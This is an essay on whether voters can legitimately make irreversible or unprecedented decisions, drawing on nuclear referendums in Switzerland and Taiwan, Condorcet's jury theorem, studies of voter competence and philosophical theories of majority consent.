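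Swiss citizens can force a vote on a new law or propose a constitutional amendment by collecting enough signatures. In 1990 they voted to stop building nuclear plants for ten years but refused, on the same day, to close the existing ones. In 2003 they declined to extend the pause. In 2016 they rejected a proposal to close three of the country's five reactors the following year. Six months later they accepted a law that banned new plants and let the existing ones run for as long as they were safe. Because the Swiss voted on new reactors and early closures separately, their opposition to both was much clearer than the Swedish position.

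Swiss voters may soon lift their ban on new nuclear power plants. The government and parliament want to lift it, and opponents gathered more than 125,000 signatures to force a referendum, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* (2026). The vote is due on 28 February 2027, less than ten years after the ban. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation* lists the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Liberal Greens among those who want to keep it. Because Swiss voters imposed the ban and will also decide whether to keep it, Switzerland avoids the Italian problem of a parliament undoing the electorate's decision.

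### Taiwan's quorum

Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, as Global Taiwan Institute's *From "Nuclear-Free Homeland" to Pragmatic Pivot* (2026) explains. It won the 2016 election promising to end nuclear power by 2025, and soon put that deadline into law. Voters repealed the deadline in November 2018. According to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026), the economy minister announced in January 2019 that no reactor would get an extension or restart, giving strong public objection as one reason. The reactors closed one by one as their forty-year licences expired, and the last, at Maanshan, stopped in May 2025, which met the deadline voters had repealed.

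The ministers could defend this apparent defiance because the vote had removed an obligation to close the reactors but had not instructed the government to keep them open.

In August 2025, at the request of opposition parties, Taiwan held a referendum on whether the Maanshan nuclear plant should continue operating, provided that regulators confirmed it was safe. Under Taiwan's referendum law, yes votes must outnumber no votes and equal at least a quarter of the electorate, a quorum of 5,000,523 that year. There were 4,341,432 yes votes and 1,511,693 no votes, so the proposal fell 659,091 votes short of the quorum despite a majority of almost three to one. Turnout was 29.5%.

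The failure is poor evidence that the public opposed the plant. A poll earlier that month, with the same wording, found that 66% agreed and 22% disagreed. A political scientist at Soochow University attributed some of the low turnout to voter fatigue after a recent round of recall elections. Lithuania had a similar result in 2008, when 91% voted to keep the Ignalina plant open but fewer than half the electorate took part. The quorum made less difference there because Lithuania had already agreed to close the plant as a condition of joining the EU, and it closed it at the end of 2009.

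Taiwan voted again on 28 November 2026, this time on the same day as local elections. Turnout rose to 62.8%, according to Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026). Preliminary results give 7,434,677 votes in favour and 4,557,768 against. That is about 3.09 million more yes votes and 3.05 million more no votes than in 2025, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. The proposal won a much smaller share of the vote than the 2025 proposal, which failed, and it seems to have passed mainly because of the date of the vote.

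The new question also had problems. It asked whether people supported using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy" as a means of abolishing the nuclear-free policy, which combines a goal, a method and an argument, and it named no reactor. ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes political scientist Wei-hao Huang, who barely saw the subject mentioned during the campaign. The cabinet said it would respect the result, but that nuclear power could return only with assured safety, social consensus and a solution for nuclear waste.

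Three days after the vote, opposition legislators asked the premier, Cho Jung-tai, whether the cabinet would change the laws that still mention a nuclear-free homeland. Cho wanted a "higher" consensus first, because voters had not said whether Taiwan should expand nuclear power in every way it could. Wang Hung-wei, an opposition legislator, asked whether "higher" consensus meant the will of the president and the premier. The head of the election commission said the government had two years to act on the result. *公投後卓揆說核能修法還要「更高」共識 王鴻薇諷：是指賴總統意志？* (黃, 2026) reports the exchange on the news site Newtalk.

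Cho's point about the ballot is reasonable, and Weinberg would have worried about the 38% who voted no. But Cho has not said how to measure consensus, so the government can decide for itself whether it has been reached. The phase-out never had to meet this condition. It began with an election victory and continued after voters opposed it in a referendum.

### What later voters could undo

Nuclear policy turned out to be easy to reverse. Parliaments or voters have reopened the question everywhere in the table except Austria, where earlier attempts failed. Building reactors after a ban is repealed is harder, because a country that has built none for thirty years has few people who know how to build or inspect one. Italy will probably need many years to rebuild that workforce.

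Closing a plant becomes harder to undo as time passes. Maanshan's owner kept the reactors in a condition that made a restart plausible and applied to run them for another twenty years. The regulator finished reviewing the restart plan in September 2026, and the economy minister has said the plant could restart as early as 2028, according to World Nuclear News. Nobody could do the same with Zwentendorf, which its owners have partly dismantled, or with the Italian plants.

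Nuclear waste is the one effect in these cases that no later majority can undo. Once a reactor has run, voting to close it only limits how much more spent fuel it produces. Italy's reactors stopped decades ago, but the country still has no permanent store for their waste. Sweden is building one, and the fuel in it will have to stay isolated for about 100,000 years. Nuclear Green argues that the molten-salt reactor, which Weinberg's own laboratory developed, could have made the bargain obsolete. That may be true, but none of these countries used that design for its power stations.

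Of the voters in the table, only Austrians could refuse Weinberg's bargain before their country had entered it. In the other countries, governments and utilities had started the reactors years earlier, so voters could decide how long to keep producing waste but not whether their descendants would have to guard any. Either choice limited the next electorate's options, because keeping the reactors would add to the waste and closing them risked losing plants and skills.

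Power stations had used nuclear reactors since the 1950s, so these votes do not show how an electorate handles something entirely new. Austrians in 1978 could look at plants in West Germany and Switzerland, Swedes had six reactors of their own, and Italians in 2011 had seen what happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Few of these voters knew what it was like to live near a serious accident, but they could consult the record of past accidents. There is also little sign that living with reactors changed what people valued, as Paul's second condition requires. People use electricity from a reactor just as they use any other electricity. Italian voters turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, but they could have learned from those disasters without changing their basic values.

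## Can voters judge a technical question that has no precedent?

Few of the Austrians who voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in 1978 had studied reactor safety or nuclear waste storage. However, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet argued in 1785 that a large group of mediocre judges can be almost infallible under certain conditions. Some philosophers defend democracy both because it is fair and because it tends to reach good decisions, but they still disagree about whether Condorcet's conditions ever hold.

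### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. List (2011), in *The Logical Space of Democracy*, gives as examples whether a defendant is guilty and whether a policy will avert a crisis. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p, which is greater than one half. The votes are also independent, so finding out that one voter was right does not change the probability that another was. If n people vote and n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

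P = Σ n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every way of getting a correct majority. With three voters and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them.

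If each voter has a probability p = 0.51 of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles closer to 51%, which is enough to win. At p = 0.49, the share settles closer to 49%, so a majority of 10,001 is right only about 2% of the time, and it would be far better to let one voter decide alone. Condorcet himself warned against large assemblies of badly informed people and thought graver decisions needed larger majorities.

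With more than two options, majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose a third of voters rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as List explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes an extension to several options, in which the option with the most votes is almost certainly correct if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. This extension doesn't help with a ballot like the Brexit one, where "Leave" covered several incompatible policies. Whether leaving was correct might depend on which of them the government chose later.

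### Voters who read the same newspapers

A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not make the votes independent in Condorcet's sense, because voters see the same evidence, use the same concepts and hear the same speeches. Misleading evidence will mislead many of them at once.

Suppose 10,001 people vote, and each copies the recommendation of one of five newspapers with roughly equal readerships. Each recommendation is right with probability 0.51, independently of the others. Each voter is still right with probability 0.51, but the majority is right only when at least three of the recommendations are. This happens about 52% of the time, the same as for five independent voters in Condorcet's model.

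Real voters do not simply copy a newspaper, so a more general measure is useful. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters being right, which is 0 if their votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The effective number of independent voters is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 10,001 voters and a correlation of only 0.01, the effective number is about 99. A majority of 99 independent voters with p = 0.51 is right about 58% of the time, compared with 98% for 10,001 independent voters. Adding ten million more voters with the same correlation would raise the effective number only to about 100.

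### Dietrich's dilemma

Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that defining independence more carefully makes the theorem's other assumption, competence, hard to justify. The probabilities in the theorem can describe either one particular question or a whole class of questions. On Dietrich's account, independence is plausible only when they describe a particular question, and competence only when they describe a class.

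Suppose we hold fixed everything that could affect more than one judge in a single criminal trial, including the testimony, the judges' discussion, the temperature of the room and, in Dietrich's example, birdsong that puts people in an optimistic mood. The judges then differ only in private ways, such as how well each of them slept, so their votes are independent. But we can't tell whether p, the probability that a judge votes correctly, is above one half for this trial. If the evidence points strongly towards guilt, p is close to 1 if the defendant is guilty, but close to 0 if the defendant is innocent and has, for example, confessed to protect the real murderer. To know which, an observer would have to know whether the defendant is guilty, which is what the vote was supposed to settle.

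Across all criminal trials, misleading confessions are rare, so it is reasonable to think that a judge is right more than half the time. A judge who noticed that they were usually wrong could do better by voting against their own opinion. But across all trials, the judges' errors are not independent. If the first 99 of 100 judges turn out to have been wrong about a case, the evidence was probably misleading, and the hundredth judge was probably wrong too.

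Dietrich and the political theorist Kai Spiekermann later proved a theorem with weaker assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The theorem allows for evidence that misleads voters on some questions, as long as helpful evidence is at least as common as equally misleading evidence. Larger groups are still more reliable, but instead of approaching certainty, their reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is helpful plus half the probability that it favours neither side. If the evidence is helpful on 70% of questions, neutral on 10% and misleading on 20%, even an enormous electorate will be correct about 75% of the time.

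This seems a much more believable account of what voting can do. But to apply it, we need a set of similar questions, such as the cases criminal courts hear, in which we can count how often the evidence misled people. A country deciding on something that no country has done before may not have such a set.

### When the dispute is partly about values

Condorcet's theorem also requires the question to have a correct answer independent of the vote. There is a correct answer to whether a reactor's containment will withstand an explosion, but it is less obvious that there is one to whether cheap electricity is worth a small risk of a large accident. Most referendums combine both types of question.

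Some philosophers think that moral questions have correct answers. If they do, the theorem could still apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard of correctness could even be one the society has constructed for itself, provided the society settled on it before the vote. David Estlund and Hélène Landemore, two leading defenders of democracy on the grounds that it produces good judgments, use a less demanding standard and mostly ask whether democracies avoid disasters. People who disagree about the best healthcare system can still agree that a system that leaves most people without a doctor is bad.

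We could also let the correct answer differ between voters. If each person judges which option is better for them, and most people judge this well, the majority chooses what is better for most people. But the result doesn't reflect how much each person gains or loses. Suppose storing nuclear waste in a valley would save a million households a few euros a year and make life much worse for a thousand residents. If everyone voted and judged their own interests perfectly, the majority would choose to store the waste there.

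A ballot also collects a single answer to the factual and moral questions. The Brexit result does not separate Leave voters who accepted an economic cost from those who expected none, so we can't use it to judge how competent those voters were. A decision that will change what people value also raises Ullmann-Margalit's problem of whether to judge it by the old values or the new ones.

### Nobody has a track record

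We would normally use voters' past record to judge whether they do better than a coin toss. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton visited a cattle fair where people had paid to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The middle guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. Many of the entrants had presumably handled cattle and learned from earlier mistakes, and the answer was available soon afterwards.

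In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon calls this sort of check calibration and thinks it can also work for politics. We can test a decision method on questions with uncontroversial answers and then cautiously trust it on disputed ones. Estlund suggests checking how well democracies avoid evils such as famine and genocide. Hannon also cites a logic puzzle in which people must choose the cards that would test a rule. About 15% solve it alone, but up to 80% do after discussing it in a group.

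Hannon admits that success in one domain may not carry over to another. This problem is greatest for a question without precedent. A group that has discussed a card puzzle can recognize the solution when someone explains it, but no one can recognize the right answer about a new kind of society that way. A democracy's record of preventing famine is evidence about dangers that people already understood.

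Experts can judge such a question better than voters, though not always by much. The philosopher Fabienne Peter imagines a town deciding whether to build a bridge, where the only question is whether the design is stable, and the town engineer can answer it. Voting on it would be pointless and dangerous, and we should ask the engineer instead. We trust the engineer partly because earlier bridges built by the same methods are still standing. If the bridge used a completely new material, the engineer would still know a great deal of physics but would have no record of predicting how such bridges fail.

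Most unprecedented questions have some familiar parts, on which experts may have excellent records. The physicists who designed the first power reactors understood fission very well, but they had no comparable record of predicting how utilities would run the plants for forty years or whether governments would find somewhere to put the waste. Voters, and perhaps the experts themselves, can easily mistake a record on the familiar parts for a record on the whole question.

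One way around the problem, which Hannon takes from Felix Gerlsbeck, is to ask only whether a decision improved a situation that everybody disliked. If growth is slow, either a stimulus or a tax cut may help, and it isn't essential to find the better one. But Gerlsbeck assumes that people can review and revise the policy later. Finding out that a decision was a mistake is much less useful if they can't reverse it.

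### Fluoride in the water

Fluoridation was nearly new when Americans began voting on it. In January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. Researchers planned to compare its children with those of nearby Muskegon for fifteen years, but the US Public Health Service endorsed fluoridation in 1950, before the trial ended. After eleven years, decay among Grand Rapids children born since 1945 had fallen by more than 60%.

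Voters were much less enthusiastic about fluoridation than dentists were. Opponents forced hundreds of local referendums in the 1950s and 1960s and won most of them. The sociologists Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal compared several hundred cities in *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969) and found that cities were less likely to adopt fluoridation when the public took a larger part in the decision. Part of the difference may be selection, because referendums were more likely where many people already objected.

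If fluoridation was the correct answer, these votes fit the pessimistic half of Condorcet's theorem, because majorities rejected a measure that officials were right to adopt. But the hundreds of failures are not independent evidence, because the same national campaigns supplied arguments to many towns. Voters also had no easy way to weigh a few scientists who warned of poisoning against a large majority who did not, and someone who sees experts disagree about the drinking water may reasonably prefer to leave it alone.

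Experience did not settle the matter either. In 2013 voters in Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation by about 61% to 39%, even though they had a record that earlier voters lacked, going back nearly seventy years to when Grand Rapids began fluoridating its water. Some objected to the city's giving everyone a treatment that individuals had not agreed to, and evidence about dental health cannot refute that objection.

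The scientific answer has also become less simple. The benefit of fluoridating water is much smaller now that most people use fluoride toothpaste. A 2024 Cochrane review estimated it at about a quarter of a decayed baby tooth prevented per child. That year the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are linked to lower IQ in children. That is about twice the level recommended for American tap water, and the program did not have enough data to say whether the recommended level has any such effect. Someone judging the votes of the 1950s today would therefore use different evidence than someone judging them in 1960, but this does not show that the voters were right, since they had little of this evidence and tooth decay was then far worse.

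### Insurance in California

Voters may not need to understand a question themselves if they can work out whom to trust. In November 1988 Californians faced five rival measures on insurance reform. Car insurance was expensive, the legislature had failed to agree on a reform, and the campaigns spent over $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry. The Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll* lists the main sponsors as trial lawyers for Proposition 100, insurers for 104 and 106, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader for 103.

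Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to test whether badly informed voters voted like well-informed ones on five insurance measures. The poll tested what voters knew about the contents of the measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. On all five measures, the share voting yes among voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position was within 2.5 percentage points of the share among the best-informed voters, who did well on both. Among those who knew neither, the gap ranged from about 8 to 49 points. It was largest on Nader's measure, the only one to pass, with 51% of the vote.

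The match was probably not quite so close, though knowing who was on which side still helped a great deal. The quiz gave credit for boxes correctly left blank, so someone guessing at random had nearly an even chance of counting as well informed. If we add one for each correct tick and subtract one for each wrong tick, the gap for people who knew only the industry's position grows to between 3 and 8 points. For people who knew neither, it is between 11 and 36 points.

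Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, counts a voter as competent if she makes the same choice she would have made with different information, such as more information. This is a sensible standard for ballot measures on car insurance, but it does not establish that the well-informed voters were right. If they had all misunderstood the measures, the shortcut that helped other voters choose as they did would have led those voters to the same mistake.

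A later study gave less reason to think that knowledge helps voters. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 voters leaving polling places in San Diego in November 2008, about half of those they approached. They asked voters whether they wanted substantially more renewable power even if it cost more, then compared the answers with votes on Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Most votes matched the answers. But voters who knew basic facts about the measure, or knew that the utilities opposed it, voted in line with their answers no more often than voters who knew neither.

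Many people who wanted more renewable energy voted no, while far fewer who did not want it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues see this as a "defensive no", a cautious response to a complicated proposal, although they accept that some of these voters may have thought this particular measure was bad. The sample was also unusually educated, with 72% of those over 25 holding a college degree, compared with 35% in the city's 2000 census. Voting no is a reasonable precaution when the present arrangement is tolerable and likely to last, but it offers no protection if refusing the change is also dangerous.

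Shortcuts depend on someone knowing the answer. In the model that Lupia developed with Mathew McCubbins, a voter who cannot check a speaker's claims will follow advice only if she believes that the speaker knows more than she does and probably shares her interests. Following the advice helps her only if she is right about the speaker. An opponent's advice can also be useful if she knows to do the opposite. Californians could infer something from the insurers' opposition to Proposition 103 because insurers understood their own business and knew what the measure would cost them.

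When a choice has no precedent, a group's position shows what it hopes for or fears, but the group may have misjudged its own interests. Many British fishermen, for example, campaigned to leave the EU and were then bitterly disappointed by the terms. Lupia and McCubbins, quoted in Newswise (1998), say that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", but not full information. If the choice is new enough, voters and their advisers may both lack that ability.

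### Extra votes for people who know more

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions on important matters. We would not enforce a guilty verdict from a jury that had ignored the evidence, and he thinks an ignorant electorate wrongs people in a similar way, since they cannot escape its decisions. He favours experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version would give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge.

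The mathematics partly supports him. When votes are independent and the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand, the best rule gives each voter a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A group of one expert with p = 0.9 and four other people with p = 0.6 is right about 79% of the time under simple majority rule. Under the best weights, the expert outweighs the other four combined, and the group is right 90% of the time. A voter with p = 0.5 gets no weight, and one with a lower p gets a negative weight.

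But we have to know each person's p for the question at hand to set these weights. A test of general political knowledge does not measure it, because someone may know how many senators there are and still have no idea what will happen after an unprecedented change. If the expert's true p on the new question is 0.5, the weighted vote is no more accurate than a coin toss.

Estlund rejects epistocracy, though he accepts that some people are wiser than others. He argues that nobody can identify the wiser people beyond reasonable doubt, so those given fewer votes could reasonably object to being ruled by the rest, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. This is a stricter standard than we apply to medical boards, which decide who may operate without proof beyond reasonable doubt that they choose well. However, medical boards can look at what happened to earlier patients, and a board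 that certified voters for a question without precedent would have no comparable evidence.

Another worry is that people who pass the test would differ from the rest of the population in other ways, such as income and race, and might neglect the interests of those who fail. To correct for this, Brennan suggests that everyone vote, take the test and record their demographic details, so that statisticians can estimate how the population would have voted if everyone had passed. This adjusts for the demographic differences, but it assumes that well-informed poor people want what other poor people would want if they knew more. That assumption could be wrong, because education may have changed what well-informed people want in ways that go beyond the knowledge it gave them.

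Landemore replies in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a group's judgment depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. She draws on a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which teams search for the best solution to a problem. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen team beats a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals think alike and get stuck in the same places. Landemore argues that it is safest to include everyone, because nobody knows which problems a country will face and therefore whose way of thinking it will need.

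The effective number of voters shows why she could be right. Suppose a large group of experts has p = 0.6, but their training makes them err together, with a correlation of 0.2. They are equivalent to about five independent voters, and their majority is right about 68% of the time. If the general public has only p = 0.53 but a correlation of 0.002, it is equivalent to about 500 independent voters, and its majority is right about 91% of the time. These figures are invented, and small changes reverse the result. With p = 0.47, the public's majority would be right only about 9% of the time.

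Landemore's argument seems strongest for deliberation, where one person can notice what another has missed. Voters in a referendum can only accept or reject a proposal, which is one reason she has since put more hope in citizens' assemblies. Team members in the Hong and Page model can also see whether each proposed solution is better than the last, which no electorate can do when the choice is unprecedented.

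Many democrats would reject epistocracy even if it made better decisions, because they think each citizen is entitled to an equal say. Hannon calls this view proceduralism and contrasts it with Estlund's view that a democracy has no right to obedience unless it does better than a random choice. Estlund can judge democracy by its general record, so one unprecedented question does not disqualify it. But a defender of a vote on such a question cannot use that record to show that the majority was probably right. Having an equal say still gives people a reason to accept the result, particularly when the experts who might have decided instead have no record on the question either.

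## Do outvoted citizens consent to a decision that cannot be undone?

More than 16 million people voted for the United Kingdom to remain in the European Union, but the majority's decision to leave applied to them too. They did not consent to leaving in the ordinary sense. Some philosophers hold that outvoted citizens have consented, either by belonging to a society that decides by majority or by taking part in the vote. Others accept that outvoted citizens have not consented and look for another reason why they should accept defeat. Most of these philosophers had ordinary laws in mind, which a later parliament can repeal.

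### Agreeing in advance to lose

John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, so nobody can come under a government without consenting to it. Everyone who founds a society must therefore agree to join, but after that the majority decides for all. Members who lose a vote have already agreed to this procedure.

Locke thought that joining a society had to include agreeing to be bound by its majority. He argued that a community is one body and can move in only one direction, so it must go where the "greater force" of the majority carries it. If members could ignore any decision they disliked, they would be as free as before and would have agreed to nothing. The society also could not wait for unanimity, because some members are always ill or busy and the rest have different opinions and interests.

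Robert Paul Wolff, a philosophical anarchist, replies to Locke in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) that small groups often dominate large ones, so the majority is not always the greater force. If Locke meant moral force, he still had to explain why being outnumbered gives anyone a duty to obey. Wolff accepts that a promise to obey the majority would create an obligation. But the founders could have promised to obey a king, or a new dictator chosen by lot every day, so the promise does not explain what is special about majorities. He also thinks that anyone who makes such a promise gives up their autonomy, the responsibility to judge for themselves what to do, and he calls the result "voluntary slavery". That seems too strong for ordinary politics, where the losers can keep arguing and may get the law repealed, but it is less of an exaggeration when they can never reverse the decision.

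A. John Simmons (1979) raises a more basic problem in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. Consent theorists first held that only personal consent can place someone under a government, but people alive today were not party to the founders' agreement. Locke accepted that parents cannot commit their children, but he held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads tacitly consents to obey its laws.

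Simmons thinks silence can be consent only under certain conditions. Suppose a chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday and asks for objections. Members who say nothing have consented, because they know what their silence means, have time to object, and can do so easily and without serious harm. If they had to cut off an arm to object, their silence would not be consent. Few residents have ever been invited to object to their state in a comparable way.

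In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) defends Locke's idea that residence can count as consent, using the example of a party. The host announces that anyone who stays past ten agrees to help pay for the cleaning. If a guest hears this but loses track of time and stays until 10:30, she owes the money, even though she never intended to agree. Puryear argues that residents can likewise consent without intending to, as long as we can reasonably expect them to know that staying counts as consent and roughly what they are consenting to.

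This argument works better for taxes than for a transformation of society. The guest agreed to a cleaning charge, but not to let the host sell her car. Ward gives a similar example in *Ballots as Signatures*, in which someone promises a friend in a bar to "have his back". Depending on their friendship, this may mean helping him flirt but not joining a brawl he starts. Citizens who accept majority rule presumably have in mind the kinds of decisions governments usually make. War is one of these, and it kills people. Locke's founders united partly to defend themselves, so their agreement may cover some irreversible decisions, but it is hard to believe that it covers a change nobody had imagined.

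### Was the minority mistaken?

Jean-Jacques Rousseau asked how people can be free while they obey laws they voted against. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he answered that voters should judge whether a proposal fits the general will, which all citizens share and which aims at the common good, rather than state their own preferences. In his view, those who lose have learned that they were mistaken about the general will, and winning would have given them something they did not really want.

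Wolff illustrates Rousseau's reasoning with a traveller who wants to go to Boston but misunderstands which track the conductor is pointing at and runs for the Philadelphia train. A conductor who pushes him onto the Boston train stops him from boarding the one he is running for but gets him where he wants to go. The example depends on the conductor knowing which train goes to Boston. Rousseau's argument likewise depends on the majority being right about the common good, and Wolff sees no reason to think it always is.

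Condorcet's jury theorem gives outvoted citizens a reason to doubt their own opinion: if voters tend to be right and don't all make the same mistakes, the majority is probably right. This reason is weak when a question has no precedent, because nobody knows whether voters do better than chance on it. Even a strong reason for self-doubt is not consent. A patient may be foolish to refuse an operation that five surgeons recommend, but if she refuses, she has not consented to it. And if the majority is wrong about an irreversible decision, the country cannot correct the mistake later, as it usually could with other decisions.

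### Consenting by voting

The philosopher Peter Singer (1973) argues in *Democracy and disobedience* that people who voluntarily take part in a vote lead others to expect that they will accept the result. This gives them a duty to accept it, as if they had consented, even if they privately never agreed to do so. His argument doesn't rely on a founding agreement or a shared will.

This argument has an advantage over Locke's for irreversible decisions. Someone who votes in a referendum on a permanent change knows the change is on the ballot, so she cannot complain that she never imagined it.

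Simmons agrees that some acts can create the same duties as consent without being consent. People who join a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions even though they never said they would. But he thinks something other than consent must then explain the duty, such as the benefits they get from the game. If so, outvoted citizens have a duty of fairness, and we have to ask whether the vote was fair to them.

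Ward thinks a vote can be real consent where people generally understand it that way. Voters then consent by default, unless they can signal that they mean something different. A ballot paper gives them no way to do this. A voter may believe the country has no right to make the decision at all, and vote no because that is the only way to help stop it. If voting counts as agreement, she can withhold her consent only by not voting, which makes the result she opposes more likely.

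Singer's argument also covers too few people. Eligible voters who stayed at home in 2016 did nothing that counts as consent, and neither did the 2.15 million EU citizens whom Parliament excluded from voting, but the government expected all of them to obey the resulting laws. Singer's argument would place the duty to obey on Remain voters, who had tried to prevent the change.

### Accepting defeat without having consented

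Jeremy Waldron bases majority rule on equal respect. According to Novak's *Majority Rule* (2014), Waldron argues that any other principle could give one person's view more weight only by giving someone else's less. If 48% of voters could block a change that 52% wanted, each opponent's vote would count for more than each supporter's. On this view, dissenters who obstruct the result claim more than their share of power, however good their reasons.

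Novak traces the argument to a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. For a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (counting a tie as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. Treating both options alike is questionable if only one of them is permanent. A country that votes to wait can still choose the change next year, but it can't undo an irreversible change, which is one argument for requiring more than a simple majority to approve one. But waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a species dies out because voters postponed its rescue.

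In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people who disagree about justice can still see that their society treats them as equals if each has an equal say. He concludes that outvoted citizens have a duty to accept even a decision they think unjust, because overriding it would put their own judgment above everyone else's. The duty no longer holds if the majority has denied their equality, for instance by taking away their vote.

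*Is the Majority Always Right?* (Vandamme, 2019) reviews a book by the political philosopher Didier Mineur, whose position Vandamme considers very close to Christiano's. Mineur holds that majority decisions lose their authority if they deprive some citizens of rights that others keep, abandon majority rule itself, or settle a conflict between groups with fixed interests, such as two ethnic groups. An irreversible decision need not do any of these things. For example, a decision to build a dam might be permanent and still treat everyone as an equal.

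David Estlund uses the term "normative consent" for cases where people are bound as if they had consented, because refusing would be wrong. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help the injured. It would be wrong for the passenger to refuse her authority, so Estlund concludes that she has it even if he does refuse. Citizens are in a similar position if it would be wrong to refuse the authority of a fair procedure that does better than chance. Hall, in a thesis from Arizona State University, objects that normative consent cannot establish political authority, and that if it could, people would owe obedience to whichever procedure produced the best judgments, democratic or not.

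The passenger has no good reason to refuse, because people may die while he argues. If a country could delay a permanent change for ten years without much harm, it is much harder to show that a dissenter would be wrong to refuse consent.

If Simmons and Wolff are right and all these accounts fail, dissenters have no special duty to obey. They still have ordinary moral duties, such as the duty not to harm people, and would have to judge each decision on its merits. Singer thinks citizens owe much more obedience than that, but even he thinks they may disobey a genuine majority in extreme circumstances.

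### Losing once and losing for good

Defenders of majority rule often point out that people who lose one vote may win a later one. Gosepath (2001), in *Democracy out of Reason?*, allows that a society may have to settle moral disputes by majority "at least for the moment", but says it must stay willing to revoke the decision if better arguments appear. A society cannot meet this condition when the decision is irreversible.

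Suppose someone has a 45% chance of losing each of 20 independent votes. She can expect to win 11 of them, and the chance that she loses all 20 is 0.45²⁰, or about 1 in 8.6 million. If the country instead makes a single permanent decision, she has a 45% chance of losing for good. Waldron's argument applies to both cases, because the rule is the same and her vote counts equally. But if she loses the single decision, she has no later votes to make up for it.

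The calculation depends on the votes being independent. In a country where everyone votes with their ethnic group, a member of a group with 45% of the voters will lose all 20 votes. Unionists, for example, won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament between 1921 and 1972, so the nationalist minority never governed. Mineur holds that members of such minorities have no duty to obey.

People who lose an irreversible vote are not usually a permanent minority, because they can still win votes on other subjects. Whether those wins compensate them depends on what they have lost. A family whose valley is flooded for a reservoir gains little from winning a vote on bus fares. If the irreversible decision matters more to them than all the other votes together, they are not much better off than a permanent minority.

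The sociologist Georg Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, expects minorities to accept defeat more readily if they think the decision is reversible. He expects the same if they care about the outcome no more than the majority does, or if they do not all live in one region. These are hypotheses about what people will accept, not what they ought to accept. Novak points out that minorities also accept one-off votes, such as referendums on joining the EU, where they cannot count on winning next time. However, she notes that some governments held a second referendum after voters rejected a treaty, so these votes were not always final. Losers may also comply only because resistance would be hopeless, which Vobruba calls subjugation.

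Wolff discusses an alternative to majority rule in which everyone writes down a choice and the state draws one paper from a basket. A group with 45% of the votes would then win 45% of the time instead of never, and Remain would have had a 48% chance of winning the 2016 Brexit referendum. Wolff thinks chance is a sensible way to decide when nobody can estimate the outcomes, as when someone lost in a forest has no idea which path leads out. But he rejects it for settling disagreements, because he thinks rational people of good will must have some way to resolve them. A more practical objection is that a permanent change wanted by only 5% of voters would have a 5% chance of being imposed on everyone.

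### Mosquitoes in the Florida Keys

All these arguments assume that it is clear which group should vote. In the Florida Keys, a chain of islands that forms part of Monroe County, settling this was the main difficulty. The British company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified male mosquitoes in Key Haven, a small community in the Keys. The males would mate with wild females of a species that carries Zika and dengue, and their offspring would die young. US regulators approved the trial in August 2016. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically Modified Mosquitoes the Key to Eliminating Zika*, the local mosquito control district then put two non-binding questions to voters because many residents objected.

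In November 2016, 58% of voters in Monroe County supported a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, while 65% of those in Key Haven opposed it, as CIDRAP's *Florida split over genetically modified mosquitoes* reports. The district's chairman, quoted in Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*, said only two precincts in the county had voted against it.

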